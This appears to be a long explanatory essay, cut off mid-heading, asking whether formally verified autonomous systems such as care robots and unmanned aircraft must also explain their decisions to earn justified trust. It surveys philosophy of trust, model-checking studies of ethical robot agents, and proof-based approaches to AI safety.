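# Must a trusted autonomous system explain itself? Verified behaviour and the ability to justify decisions

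## Trust, verification and explanation: the terms of the dispute

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions without a person deciding each one. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and robots that look after patients do this to varying degrees. Two lines of research aim to make it reasonable to trust such machines. Researchers in machine ethics build moral constraints or moral reasoning into them, and since about 2015 some have worked on proving mathematically that a machine's decision program follows a stated ethical code. Researchers in machine explainability try to build machines that can explain to people why they acted as they did. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether such a proof makes an explanation unnecessary.

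Suppose a care robot serves three patients in separate rooms. When one of them calls, the robot comes to the door, then turns round and drives off to its charging station while the patient's daughter watches from the corridor. No one is harmed, but she now has to decide whether to keep leaving her father in the robot's care. The hospital could give her a certificate stating that engineers have proved the robot's program never breaks the ward's rules about whom to serve first. Or it could explain that the robot left because its program could not tell how urgent the call was, its battery was low, and another patient was more likely to be in danger.

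The scene is adapted from *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), in which Baum, Hermanns and Speith predict that people who saw a robot turn away like this would not come to trust it. Their prediction concerns what people would feel, which is separate from what would entitle the daughter to trust the robot. She might like or dislike a machine regardless of how good her grounds are for trusting it.

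### What a proof proves

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe autonomous systems as ones that "decide for themselves what to do and when to do it". With ordinary software, they point out, engineers ask what the program does and when. With an autonomous system, they often also need to know why it chose one course over another. The people who verify such systems are therefore already interested in the reasons for a system's choices.

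Formal verification starts from a model of the system and a specification. The model describes precisely the states the system can be in and the steps it can take from each, and the specification defines precisely what the system must or must not do. Verifying the system means showing that the model satisfies the specification, either by mathematical proof or by model checking, in which a computer checks every state the model can reach. A specification for the ward might require that the robot never set off for the charging station while it believes that a call is urgent and that it has enough charge to answer. If verification succeeds, no combination of calls, battery readings and positions in the model leads to a breach. Testing cannot give the same guarantee because it covers only some of these combinations.

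The word "believes" matters because nobody can model a real hospital exactly. Fisher and colleagues therefore verify what the decision program chooses given the information it holds, and they say plainly that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its overall effects. If a faulty battery gauge caused the system to leave a patient unattended, the proof would still hold.

The proof also takes the specification as given. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats validation as separate from verification. Verification checks whether the system does what the requirements demand, while validation checks whether the requirements "are actually what the end-users want". Suppose the ward's rules say nothing about fetching a nurse before leaving a patient who has called. A robot that leaves in silence then satisfies the specification, but the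 daughter would reply that the specification was wrong. Further proofs would not uncover the omission, because a proof only compares the robot with the rules. This is a real concern for ethical requirements, since regulators, designers and owners may each want a say in them, and Charisi and colleagues found no single clear method for writing them down.

### Records, causes and reasons

Suppose the hospital gives the daughter the robot's log instead of a certificate. The log records the robot's position, battery level and pending calls for every second of the morning. This is transparency, which means that information about how the system works or what it did is available to her. But she may well still not understand why the robot acted as it did. An explanation is an account that gives a particular person that understanding, so what counts as one depends on who is asking.

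"The battery was at 8%" is an explanation that gives a cause, and it may be all the technician who maintains the robot needs. But the daughter cannot learn from it whether leaving her father was right. "Another patient was likelier to be in danger" gives a reason. If it is true, and if danger to others ought to count, it is part of a justification of the decision, meaning an account of the reasons that make the decision right or acceptable.

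The cause of a decision can differ from what justifies it. Imagine a robot with a crude rule that sends it to charge whenever its battery falls below 10%. It would have left the father's door whatever was happening in the other rooms. The danger to the other patient may still make its leaving acceptable, by luck, but that danger played no part in the decision. If the robot cited it to the daughter, it would be giving her a good reason for leaving, but not the reason it left. The 8% battery may also be the complete cause of the robot's departure without justifying it, for instance if the robot had stood idle next to its charger all morning.

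Baum and colleagues want an account that gives both causes and reasons. They seek what the philosopher Donald Davidson called rationalizations, explanations that give the reasons for which someone acted. They propose building a robot that decides by weighing arguments, so that the stored record of the weighing can serve as the explanation. Charisi and colleagues consider simpler devices. One is a button on a care robot, marked "Why did you do that?", which would make the robot explain its last action, perhaps in synthesised speech. Another is a recorder of the robot's internal states, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, for investigators to read after an accident. The recorder provides transparency to specialists, while the button is supposed to provide explanations to patients. Neither guarantees a justification, since a robot can accurately report how it arrived at a bad decision.

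### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something else, and much of the literature is a dispute over what else it involves. Annette Baier proposed good will in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the essay from which much of this dispute starts. Her example is a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to go on buying there, and they may rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust their fellow shoppers. Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust". The difference is clearest when things go wrong, because someone who trusts can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them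 down, because they had been counting on his habits and not on his attitude to them.

Good will may not be quite the right addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the standard objections that people seem to trust strangers without assuming the strangers wish them well, and that a confidence trickster counts on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Rival accounts replace good will with a moral commitment or an interest in keeping the relationship going. The choice among these accounts matters less for machines, because nearly all of them require something that a robot appears to lack.

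Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that nobody can trust an artificial intelligence (AI) at all. Ryan sorts theories of trust into rational, affective and normative ones. Rational theories define trust as predicting that the other party will perform, whatever its motives. AI systems meet that standard, but so does any dependable appliance, and Ryan concludes that these theories describe reliance rather than trust. Affective theories, including Baier's, require the trusted party to be moved by someone counting on it, and current AI systems feel nothing. Normative theories require a party that can bear blame, and the blame for a machine's failure falls on the people who built and deployed it. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that will not run a red light while his wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down,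 but he grants that calling this betrayal would be unfair, since the robot's program left it no alternative.

Much of Ryan's conclusion follows from the definition of trust, and a reader who thinks trust is only well-founded prediction will find no argument in it that should change their mind. The conclusion still matters in practice, because calling a machine trustworthy makes it easier for its makers to avoid attention. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) similarly conclude that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which people still play a fundamental role, never to the artefact alone. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, argues against both dismissing trust in autonomous agents as misplaced and applying to them the theories made for "genuine" trust. The dispute shows no sign of being settled. Ferrario (2025) called it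 "somewhat disheartening" that the discussion was still going on. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers disagree about whether to treat the systems they describe as persons, with some proposals doing so freely and at least one basing its case for safety on preventing the system from being an agent.

If Ryan is right, the daughter cannot trust the robot in the strict sense. She still has to decide whether to leave her father in its care, and she can still be offered the certificate and the account of its reasons, so the dispute continues as one about justified reliance. She can also trust the hospital and the manufacturer in the strict sense, and ask whether they have treated her as they should if they will show her only a proof.

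On Baier's view, a person's reasons bear directly on whether to trust them, because reasons reveal good or ill will. If a robot has neither, its reasons matter to the daughter only as evidence of how it will behave next time, and proofs and performance records may be better evidence of that. The case for explanation would then have to rest either on explanations being good evidence after all or on what the people in charge of the robot owe her.

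Fisher and colleagues observe that safety assessors simply assume a human pilot means to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can inspect a program's intentions and prove that it never chooses what it believes to be dangerous. This is an advantage over guessing at a pilot's intentions. But an intention in such a program is a goal the program is currently pursuing, and on Ryan's account having such a goal does not amount to good will, because it does not involve caring what happens to the passengers.

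### Trustworthiness and good grounds

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes well-grounded trust from justified trust, which are easy to confuse when talking about machines. Trust is well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy, and justified when the person has good reason for it, such as sound evidence. The daughter could have every reason to trust a robot that turns out to have a hidden defect, in which case her trust is justified but not well-grounded. She could also trust a sound robot only because it has a friendly face, and her trust would then be well-grounded but not justified.

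In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) make justification part of the definition of trustworthiness. They call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does, if they came to believe it. "Works properly" is deliberately loose. They say that meeting every specified requirement might not be enough, and that a hiring system would have to be fair even if its requirements didn't mention fairness. Because of the second condition, a system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. In their example, a new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist who has no insight into it.

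The certificate looks weaker if the daughter is in the oncologist's place, because the engineer is the one who can follow the proof. This objection need not be decisive. As Charisi and colleagues observe, people accept surgeons, other drivers and chainsaws because of licensing and certification, and few of them could check the work behind the certificate. Still, anyone who thinks that a proof can justify the daughter's trust has to explain how the engineer's reasons for trusting the system become hers.

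According to an older idea, we would have no need to trust people if we had a guarantee that they would come through for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds this view, and Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill to the same effect. On this view, a perfect proof would replace trust rather than justify it. In practice, no proof about a care robot is perfect. The father still depends on the battery gauge and on whoever wrote the rules, so the daughter still has something to trust, or to rely on, beyond what the engineers have shown.

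### Two claims

The dispute comes down to two claims, which people often run together.

- Sufficiency: if engineers have proved that a system obeys a stated ethical code, and a person has good grounds for accepting the proof, that person is justified in trusting the system.
- Necessity: a person is justified in trusting an autonomous system only if the system can explain its decisions.

It is hard to find a named researcher who defends the sufficiency claim without qualification. Baum and colleagues attribute to unnamed "some researchers" the view that putting machine ethics into a system is enough for reasonable trust, and reject it only for systems with imperfect information, which in practice means all systems. Fisher and colleagues claim less, offering their proofs as evidence towards certification. The necessity claim appears most directly in an earlier conference paper, *From Machine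 Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, where Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018) argue that moral behaviour, "even if it were verifiable and verified", does not establish justified trust and needs the ability to explain decisions as a supplement. A year later they called explainability "at least one feasible supplement", a much weaker claim because it allows for others.

The weaker wording is easier to defend. Sufficiency is the claim that a person with good grounds to accept that a system is verified is justified in trusting it. Necessity is the claim that a person is justified in trusting a system only if it can explain its decisions. Denying sufficiency implies that justified trust can require something besides those grounds, but not that the missing thing is an explanation. It might equally be an independent test of the battery gauge, a check of the rules with the patients who live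 under them, or a year of supervised service without a serious mistake. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) gives reports on past performance as an example of what can justify trust, and a system that cannot explain its decisions can still have a performance report. Kästner and colleagues likewise present explanation as one way among others to provide the justification their definition requires.

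Together, the two claims imply that every system a person has good grounds to regard as verified can also explain itself. Anyone who thinks that a verified robot could lack this ability, and that people could still know it to be verified, must reject at least one of the claims and may reject both. Some verified machines will be able to explain themselves. The programs that Fisher and colleagues work with represent goals and beliefs explicitly, and in their view such a program should be able to explain its choices if necessary. The features that make it possible to verify the program therefore also make it easier to explain. Only a verified machine that cannot explain itself can be used to tell the two claims apart.

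A milder version of the necessity view requires that someone be able to explain the decision, though not necessarily the machine itself. Charisi and colleagues hold that people will struggle to trust a machine if they do not understand what it does or why. An engineer could read the log and help the daughter understand this, and the robot would not need a button.

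## How a robot's ethical choices are formally verified

Engineers can already produce a certificate like the hospital's if the decision program is small. The main line of work comes from Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators, who prove properties of the part of a robot that makes choices and leave its motors and sensors to other kinds of analysis. Their later studies of ethical robots build on the method in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013).

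### Separating the choices from the machine

A robot's controller continuously adjusts things like wheel speed and occasionally makes a choice, such as which patient to visit. Engineers traditionally modelled both jobs together, but Dennis and colleagues point out that such models scale badly as the choices come to depend on more complicated reasoning. They therefore use a separate program to make the choices, called a BDI agent after its beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The rest of the program is a list of rules, each pairing a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals with something to do. While the robot is running, the agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, finds a rule whose condition holds, and carries it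 out.

This separation changes what the engineers try to prove. Ideally they would prove that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always or eventually. The box means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". Since nobody can model a real ward exactly, they settle for proving □B¬bad, where B is an added operator meaning "the agent believes". For good outcomes, they likewise prove that the robot eventually believes it has reached the patient, rather than that it eventually does.

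In this notation, the rule suggested earlier about when the ward robot may leave for its charger becomes:

□¬(B urgent_call ∧ B enough_charge ∧ leaves_for_charger)

Next, the engineers list every piece of information the program can receive from outside. For the ward robot, these might be whether a call is urgent, whether the battery will last, and whether someone else is waiting. They then build an artificial environment that can supply any combination of these at any moment. The model checker runs the agent with one combination until the agent finishes or reaches a state already checked. It then goes back to the last point where different information could have arrived, supplies that instead, and runs the agent again. It tests the property in every state and, if the property fails, reports the sequence of events that led to the failure. Three yes-or-no inputs give eight combinations per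 cycle, and each further input doubles the number, so the program has to be small.

Engineers add facts about the real ward last, as separate assumptions. If they assume that the battery gauge is accurate, for example, they can combine that assumption with the verified property to deduce something about the battery's actual charge. Dennis and colleagues count this separation as one of the method's main advantages. When engineers model the whole environment at once, their assumptions are hidden inside the model, where even they may not notice them.

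### Two robots and Asimov's laws

The most detailed example is a laboratory robot. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with two NAO humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with two objects at the far side, one of them designated as dangerous. One robot stood in for a human. It had no ethical program and walked towards its goal at about 2 centimetres a second, stopping if the other robot came within half a metre. The robot under study walked twice as fast, so it had a chance of blocking the first robot's path.

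The ethical robot had an extra layer of software between the part that proposed tasks (places to walk to) and the part that moved its legs. About once a second, the layer simulated each proposed task and predicted how close the human and the robot would come to danger. If every proposed task left the human too close to danger, a planner added three more, each a point on the human's predicted path where the robot could intercept the human. A BDI agent then chose among all the tasks, and a recorder called an "ethical black box" logged the agent's beliefs and comparisons.

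For a code of ethics the team took Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, because they are simple and well known and not because anyone should adopt them. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to allow a human to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Bremner and colleagues turned these into an ordering of tasks:

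1. The agent prefers the task that keeps the human further from danger.
2. If two tasks tie on that, it prefers the one that brings the robot closer to the objective a human has ordered it to reach.
3. If they still tie, it prefers the one that keeps the robot itself further from danger.
4. If they tie on everything so far, the agent looks at where the human is. With the human close to danger it prefers the shorter walk, since a walking robot may fall over. Otherwise it prefers the task that gives the robot longer to wait at the interception point, which leaves more room for error in the predictions.

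Ties are common because the agent treats two tasks as equal on a measure if both are good enough. In most of the trials, "good enough" for the human meant at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. Without such thresholds, a tiny change in a sensor reading could reverse the robot's decision. The thresholds are also part of the robot's ethics. The team notes that a robot with a high threshold for danger to itself would be more inclined to self-preservation, even with identically worded laws.

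The team describes five trials. In the first, the robot's own controller set the dangerous object as its goal, but the robot went to the safe object instead. In the second, the stand-in human ordered the robot to the dangerous object, and it went. In the third, the stand-in walked towards danger and the robot intercepted it. In the fourth, the robot did the same while under orders to go elsewhere, then resumed following the order. The fifth trial repeated the rescue with the tie-breaking rules switched on. The robot chose a later interception point that gave it more time to wait, and met the stand-in directly on its path. In the earlier rescues it had arrived from the side because its predictions of walking times were inaccurate. Each experiment is a single demonstration trial, which the team calls representative of others with the same settings, so the results show that the system can work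 on real robots but not how often it fails.

### What the model checker established

The team then wrote one property for each law. The property for the second law is:

□((B current(task1) ∧ P(task2 ≺ro task1)) → P(task1 ≺hd task2))

P means "the program has calculated that", ≺ro means "is better than, for the robot's objective", and ≺hd means "is better than, in terms of danger to the human". In words, if the robot has chosen task 1 even though task 2 would bring it closer to where a human ordered it to go, it must have calculated that task 2 would put the human in more danger.

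The property for the first law is that the robot never settles on a task that puts the human in significant danger when the alternative would put the human in less. The property for the third is that it accepts extra danger to itself only for the sake of the human's safety or its orders. (The article's notation is not consistent, and its printed formula for the first law has the two tasks the wrong way round if ≺ is read as it is here, so the verbal versions are the better guide.)

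To check these properties, Bremner and colleagues replaced the arena, the robot's legs and the simulator with an artificial environment. It gave the agent a set of tasks and, for each pair of tasks on each of the three main measures, one of three results: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. With two tasks, there is one pair and 27 possible combinations of results. With three tasks, there are three pairs and 19,683 combinations, before counting walking distances, waiting times and whether the human is close to danger. The team verified the two-task case in under a minute per property on a desktop computer. They stopped their first attempt at three tasks after a week, and succeeded only after adding assumptions.

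| Property | Two tasks (1,192 states) | Three tasks, with assumptions (1,708,076 states) |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |

The assumptions excluded impossible inputs. The first environment could generate a cycle in which task 1 was safer for the human than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. Real distances cannot form such a cycle. The team therefore assumed that each comparison is transitive, meaning that if one task ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first ranks above the third. They also assumed that the overall ordering is transitive and never ranks two different tasks above each other.

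Besides shrinking the search, the assumptions made it possible to prove that the robot always ends up selecting some task. Without them this is false, because an agent faced with a circle finds no best task and selects nothing. The checker quickly found such a counterexample when the team tried to prove the property without the assumptions. With the circles excluded, the proof took about three days. Checking the three laws' properties could not have revealed the problem, because they all begin "if the robot has settled on a task" and are therefore true of a robot that never settles on one.

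In a supplement to the article, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the assumptions used in the formal proof follow from ordinary facts about distances and times, provided that no two tasks score the same on any measure. They leave removing that condition to further work. They also point to a method for monitoring a deployed robot and detecting when the world doesn't match what the proof assumed.

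What the checker examined differed from what the robot ran in two ways. First, the checker used three tasks, which Bremner and colleagues argue is sufficient because the planner adds three, but in the rescue trials the agent chose among five, the three interception points and the two objects. The properties concern pairs of tasks, and the program finds the best task by comparing pairs, so it would be surprising if a property that held for three tasks failed for five, but the checker never tested five. Second, the robot ran a Python program, while the checker worked on a model that the team's software had automatically extracted from it. An error in the extraction could in principle hide an error in the program, so for full assurance the team recommends building a checker that works on Python directly.

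### Right choices and safe outcomes

Bremner and colleagues proved that the agent picks the task that the modified laws favour, whatever information it receives within those assumptions. They concede that nobody can guarantee that a robot will behave well in an unpredictable world, but they claim to show that the robot acts "for the right reasons".

Proving the three properties does not prove that no one will be harmed, which would be a much stronger result. The robot predicts where a person is going by extending a straight line in their direction of travel and picking the object nearest to that line. If the person seemed to be heading for the safe object and then swerved towards the dangerous one, they might reach it before the robot could react. Every choice the robot made would still have been correct given its predictions, and all three properties would still hold.

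Four years earlier, some of the same researchers had tried to model the outcomes as well, in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015). They started from an experiment by Winfield and others in which one small wheeled robot had to reach a target while others, standing in for humans, drove towards a hole. The robot could turn them aside by approaching them, which triggered their collision avoidance. The real robot succeeded every time when it had one human to save, but when it had two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

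A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the researchers replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and at each step each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that the first human never fell and the second fell with probability 0.71875. At least one human always survived on the grid, and both survived about 28% of the time. With real robots, at least one survived 58% of the time and both survived 9% of the time.

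Dennis and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the crudeness of the grid. In the laboratory, the humans rolled steadily towards the hole, and small differences in their starting time and direction determined who could be saved. The simulated robot also always moved first to the same far corner, which put the hole between it and the second human. Had it chosen at random among equally good squares, the figures would have been different. The calculation was exact for the simulated world, but that world differed from the laboratory in ways that mattered.

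They then verified the robot's ethical component without the grid, giving it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot does. The checker covered all 65,536 combinations and proved that the component selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same of every other action. The result doesn't depend on how fast anyone moves or where the hole is, so it holds even if the model of the floor is wrong. But for the same reason, it doesn't show how many people the robot would save.

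### When every option is bad

In the rescue trials, the robot always had a task that kept the human safe. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, considered the case where an autonomous system may have no acceptable option, and proved that their agent then chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The agent, Ethan, flies a hypothetical unmanned aircraft. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the design assumes engineers have tested or verified the aircraft's normal operation, and so treats that operation as already ethical. The agent reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, when the aircraft has to use plans that nobody has checked in advance. A planning system proposes these plans and labels each one with the ethical principles it would violate,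 and the agent compares the labels.

One of the scenarios is an emergency landing, which Dennis and Fisher (2024) retell in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. The policy ranks harm to people as the worst violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers had the checker go through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

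*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper by the same team, shows how the agent compares plans that each violate several principles. In its example, an aircraft low on fuel has three places to land, and each principle has a rank that is higher the graver it is to violate. Landing near the power lines violates principles of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. Landing in the field with people violates ranks 5 and 2, and landing on the road violates ranks 4 and 2. The agent compares the gravest violations first, so it rules out the field, the only option that violates a principle of rank 5. The other two both violate a principle of rank 4, but landing near the power lines also violates one of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

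Under this scheme, one violation of rank 5 outweighs any number of lesser ones. The agent considers only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly, so it ranks a landing that endangers one bystander equal to an otherwise identical landing that endangers twenty. The proof would also hold for a policy that accounted for severity. Whether this policy weighs harms well is for the people who choose it to decide.

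The same paper reports verifying another scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three options: turn left against the rules, make an emergency landing, or return to base at the risk of colliding with another aircraft. The intruder could appear or disappear at any moment in the model, so the checker covered every order in which the plans might be tried and fail. In each case, if the agent's chosen plan violated a principle, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and involved only 54 states. Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary and left open how well it would scale.

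The proofs about the aircraft depend on the planner's labels, just as those about the NAO robot depend on its predictions. If the planner's labels omit the people in a field, the agent may land there and still satisfy the verified property.

### Checking the rules as well as the program

Dennis and Fisher now roughly divide the properties their group has proved into verification and validation. The NAO study verified that the robot followed the chosen ethical preferences, but they later said it did not validate that those preferences matched the values of the people affected. To test a code of ethics itself, they describe a situation in which the right action is clear and check that the system takes it, as they did with the emergency landing.

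The researchers illustrate the need for such checks with a mistake they made. Their program for a smart home followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle with roots in Catholic theology. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one, however large the good. The home could switch on lights and tell people to evacuate. The researchers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because this uses electricity, and people being safe a value of +10.

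Another example was a fire at night, when people need light to find their way out. The home should switch on the lights and start the evacuation. But the doctrine forbade this plan because having the lights on counted as a slightly bad consequence and was also the means by which people would get to safety. The program applied the doctrine exactly as written, so the home would not evacuate.

The researchers had not foreseen this, and those who worked on the program could not at first agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain leading to safety. They use the case to argue against the idea that a system is correct once the people affected have approved its values. Each value in the smart home looked sensible, and they think many people would have approved them all without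 seeing what followed. By contrast, a property requiring the home to evacuate whenever there is a fire is easy for anyone to understand, and a model checker can test it against every combination of circumstances in the model.

### The method in 2026

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, found that most machine ethics projects evaluate their systems informally or not at all, and that very few back their claims with a formal proof. They propose a method for checking ethical rules that contain vague terms such as "high risk", and apply it to a medical case. The method translates the rules into a kind of graph and searches it for rules that are missing, contradictory, circular or redundant. This can show that a set of rules is coherent, but not that a robot always makes the choice the rules require. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal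 Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, stay closer to the method described here, using model checking on a system whose actions are classed as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. They built a prototype and tested whether the computation is feasible.

Engineers can already avoid the gap between the robot's program and the checker's model by checking the program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for a robot's main decisions, partly because engineers can verify it. Its example is an agent written in Gwendolen, the language that the Ethan prototype extended. Gwendolen's checker works on the code that the robot will run, so engineers don't have to extract a model as they did with the Python program. The paper also suggests translating the temporal-logic properties into ordinary language, so that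 people with no training in logic, such as the patient's daughter, can judge whether the engineers have proved what was wanted.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 2024 workshop whose participants included Dennis and Fisher, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Of its eleven case studies, which include a household robot, a nuclear inspection robot and a fire-fighting drone, only a research programme on driverless cars lists morality among the things to analyse formally. The report also describes a trade-off that limits where the method can be used. Programs built from explicit rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, but systems that learn from data usually scale better to complicated tasks.

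Every proof in this section is about explicit rules. For systems that learn their ethics from data, Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formal verification might not be possible yet, and that engineers might have to rely on testing. They suggested a compromise in which a machine learns its users' priorities but stores them as explicit rules. It could then check itself against standard scenarios whenever the rules changed, and raise an alarm if its users' preferences seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics.

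## The case that proof is enough, and what a proof leaves open

Few people who live or work with a care robot could follow the proofs that engineers have produced about ethical robots. Defenders of proof reply that people can rely on a proof without following it, because a short program can check it. The check is just as good when nobody understands the machine or trusts the company that built it.

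### Checking a proof without understanding it

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy because a program only has to confirm that the rules allow each step. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is only 300 lines of Python.

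A proof can therefore come from an unreliable source. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that large language models, programs that learn to produce text and code from vast numbers of examples, can be used to write proofs. It doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make them try again. The source can also be hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that even a machine far more capable than people cannot prove a mathematical falsehood.

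The AI company Anthropic reported in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that its language model, Claude, had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. In the process, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and specialists needed months to verify it. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines, and probably nobody will, but a person does have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure that Claude proved Fermat's claim and not a weaker one.

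The corresponding idea for software is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early applications covered modest properties such as type safety, which roughly means a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to powerful AI. An AI could write the program and the proof, but never the checker, and the hardware would run only programs that passed the check. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

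This helps explain how an engineer's reasons for trusting a robot could also become reasons for a patient's daughter to trust it. One checker can serve for every proof, and regulators, universities and rival firms can all examine its few hundred lines. The daughter still depends on other people, but now on many independent people who agree about a short program rather than on one manufacturer's account of its own product. The model checker in the Asimov experiment doesn't offer quite the same advantage. It returned a verdict without a proof that a smaller program could check, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the model checker itself.

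### Guarantees for a machine nobody understands

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns the argument into a general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it will fail. The AI itself can remain a black box. The paper draws a comparison with chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. A model of a robot's surroundings may likewise be easier to understand than the robot.

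"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10. At level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be zero. Level 10 adds that people can read the proof. According to a footnote, level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the checker. On this view, being able to follow the proof is a bonus.

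### Robots that act only on a proof

An earlier version of this idea comes from machine ethics. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that a robot perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. Such a logic has symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition, so engineers can use it to write an ethical code. If the robot cannot settle whether an action is permissible, it stops and consults a person.

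They see only two ways to establish that software deserves trust. Engineers can test it and infer from its successes that it will keep succeeding, or prove that it will behave as expected. Inferring this from tests is unreliable, because a program can pass every test and fail on the next case. They call formal proofs "perhaps the single most effective tool at our disposal for establishing trust".

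Their example is an intensive care unit with two robots on the night shift. One looks after a patient on life support, and the other looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. The first robot could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people. The second could delay the drug to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues consider four codes:

- J obliges the first robot to switch off the life support.
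- J\* includes J and also obliges the second robot to delay the drug.
- O obliges the second robot not to delay the drug.
- O\* includes O and also obliges the first robot not to switch off the life support.

The best outcome is that both patients get proper care. Automated reasoning shows that this outcome follows from O\* and from none of the other codes. O fails because it leaves the first robot without an instruction. The derivation assumes that the robots do whatever the code strictly obliges them to do, so it shows that O\* is good enough if the robots obey it. Engineers would still have to show that they do, which is the aim of the model-checking work.

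Bringsjord and colleagues name three problems with their method. The first is speed, though they expected computers to cope with the few million formulas a hospital might need. Second, the method is useless where people cannot formulate a code, and Bringsjord and colleagues strongly recommend against using robots for life-or-death work there. The third problem comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Suppose that a surgeon ought to operate, and that it ought to be the case that if he operates, he tells the patient beforehand. If he isn't going to operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he is. He doesn't operate. Standard deontic logic then implies both that he ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to.

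That is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Because one surgeon had neglected a duty, a robot limited to provably permissible actions could prove every action permissible. Any robot that works with people would need a deontic logic that avoids this problem. Some exist, and Bringsjord and colleagues were adapting them.

### Who thinks that proof is enough

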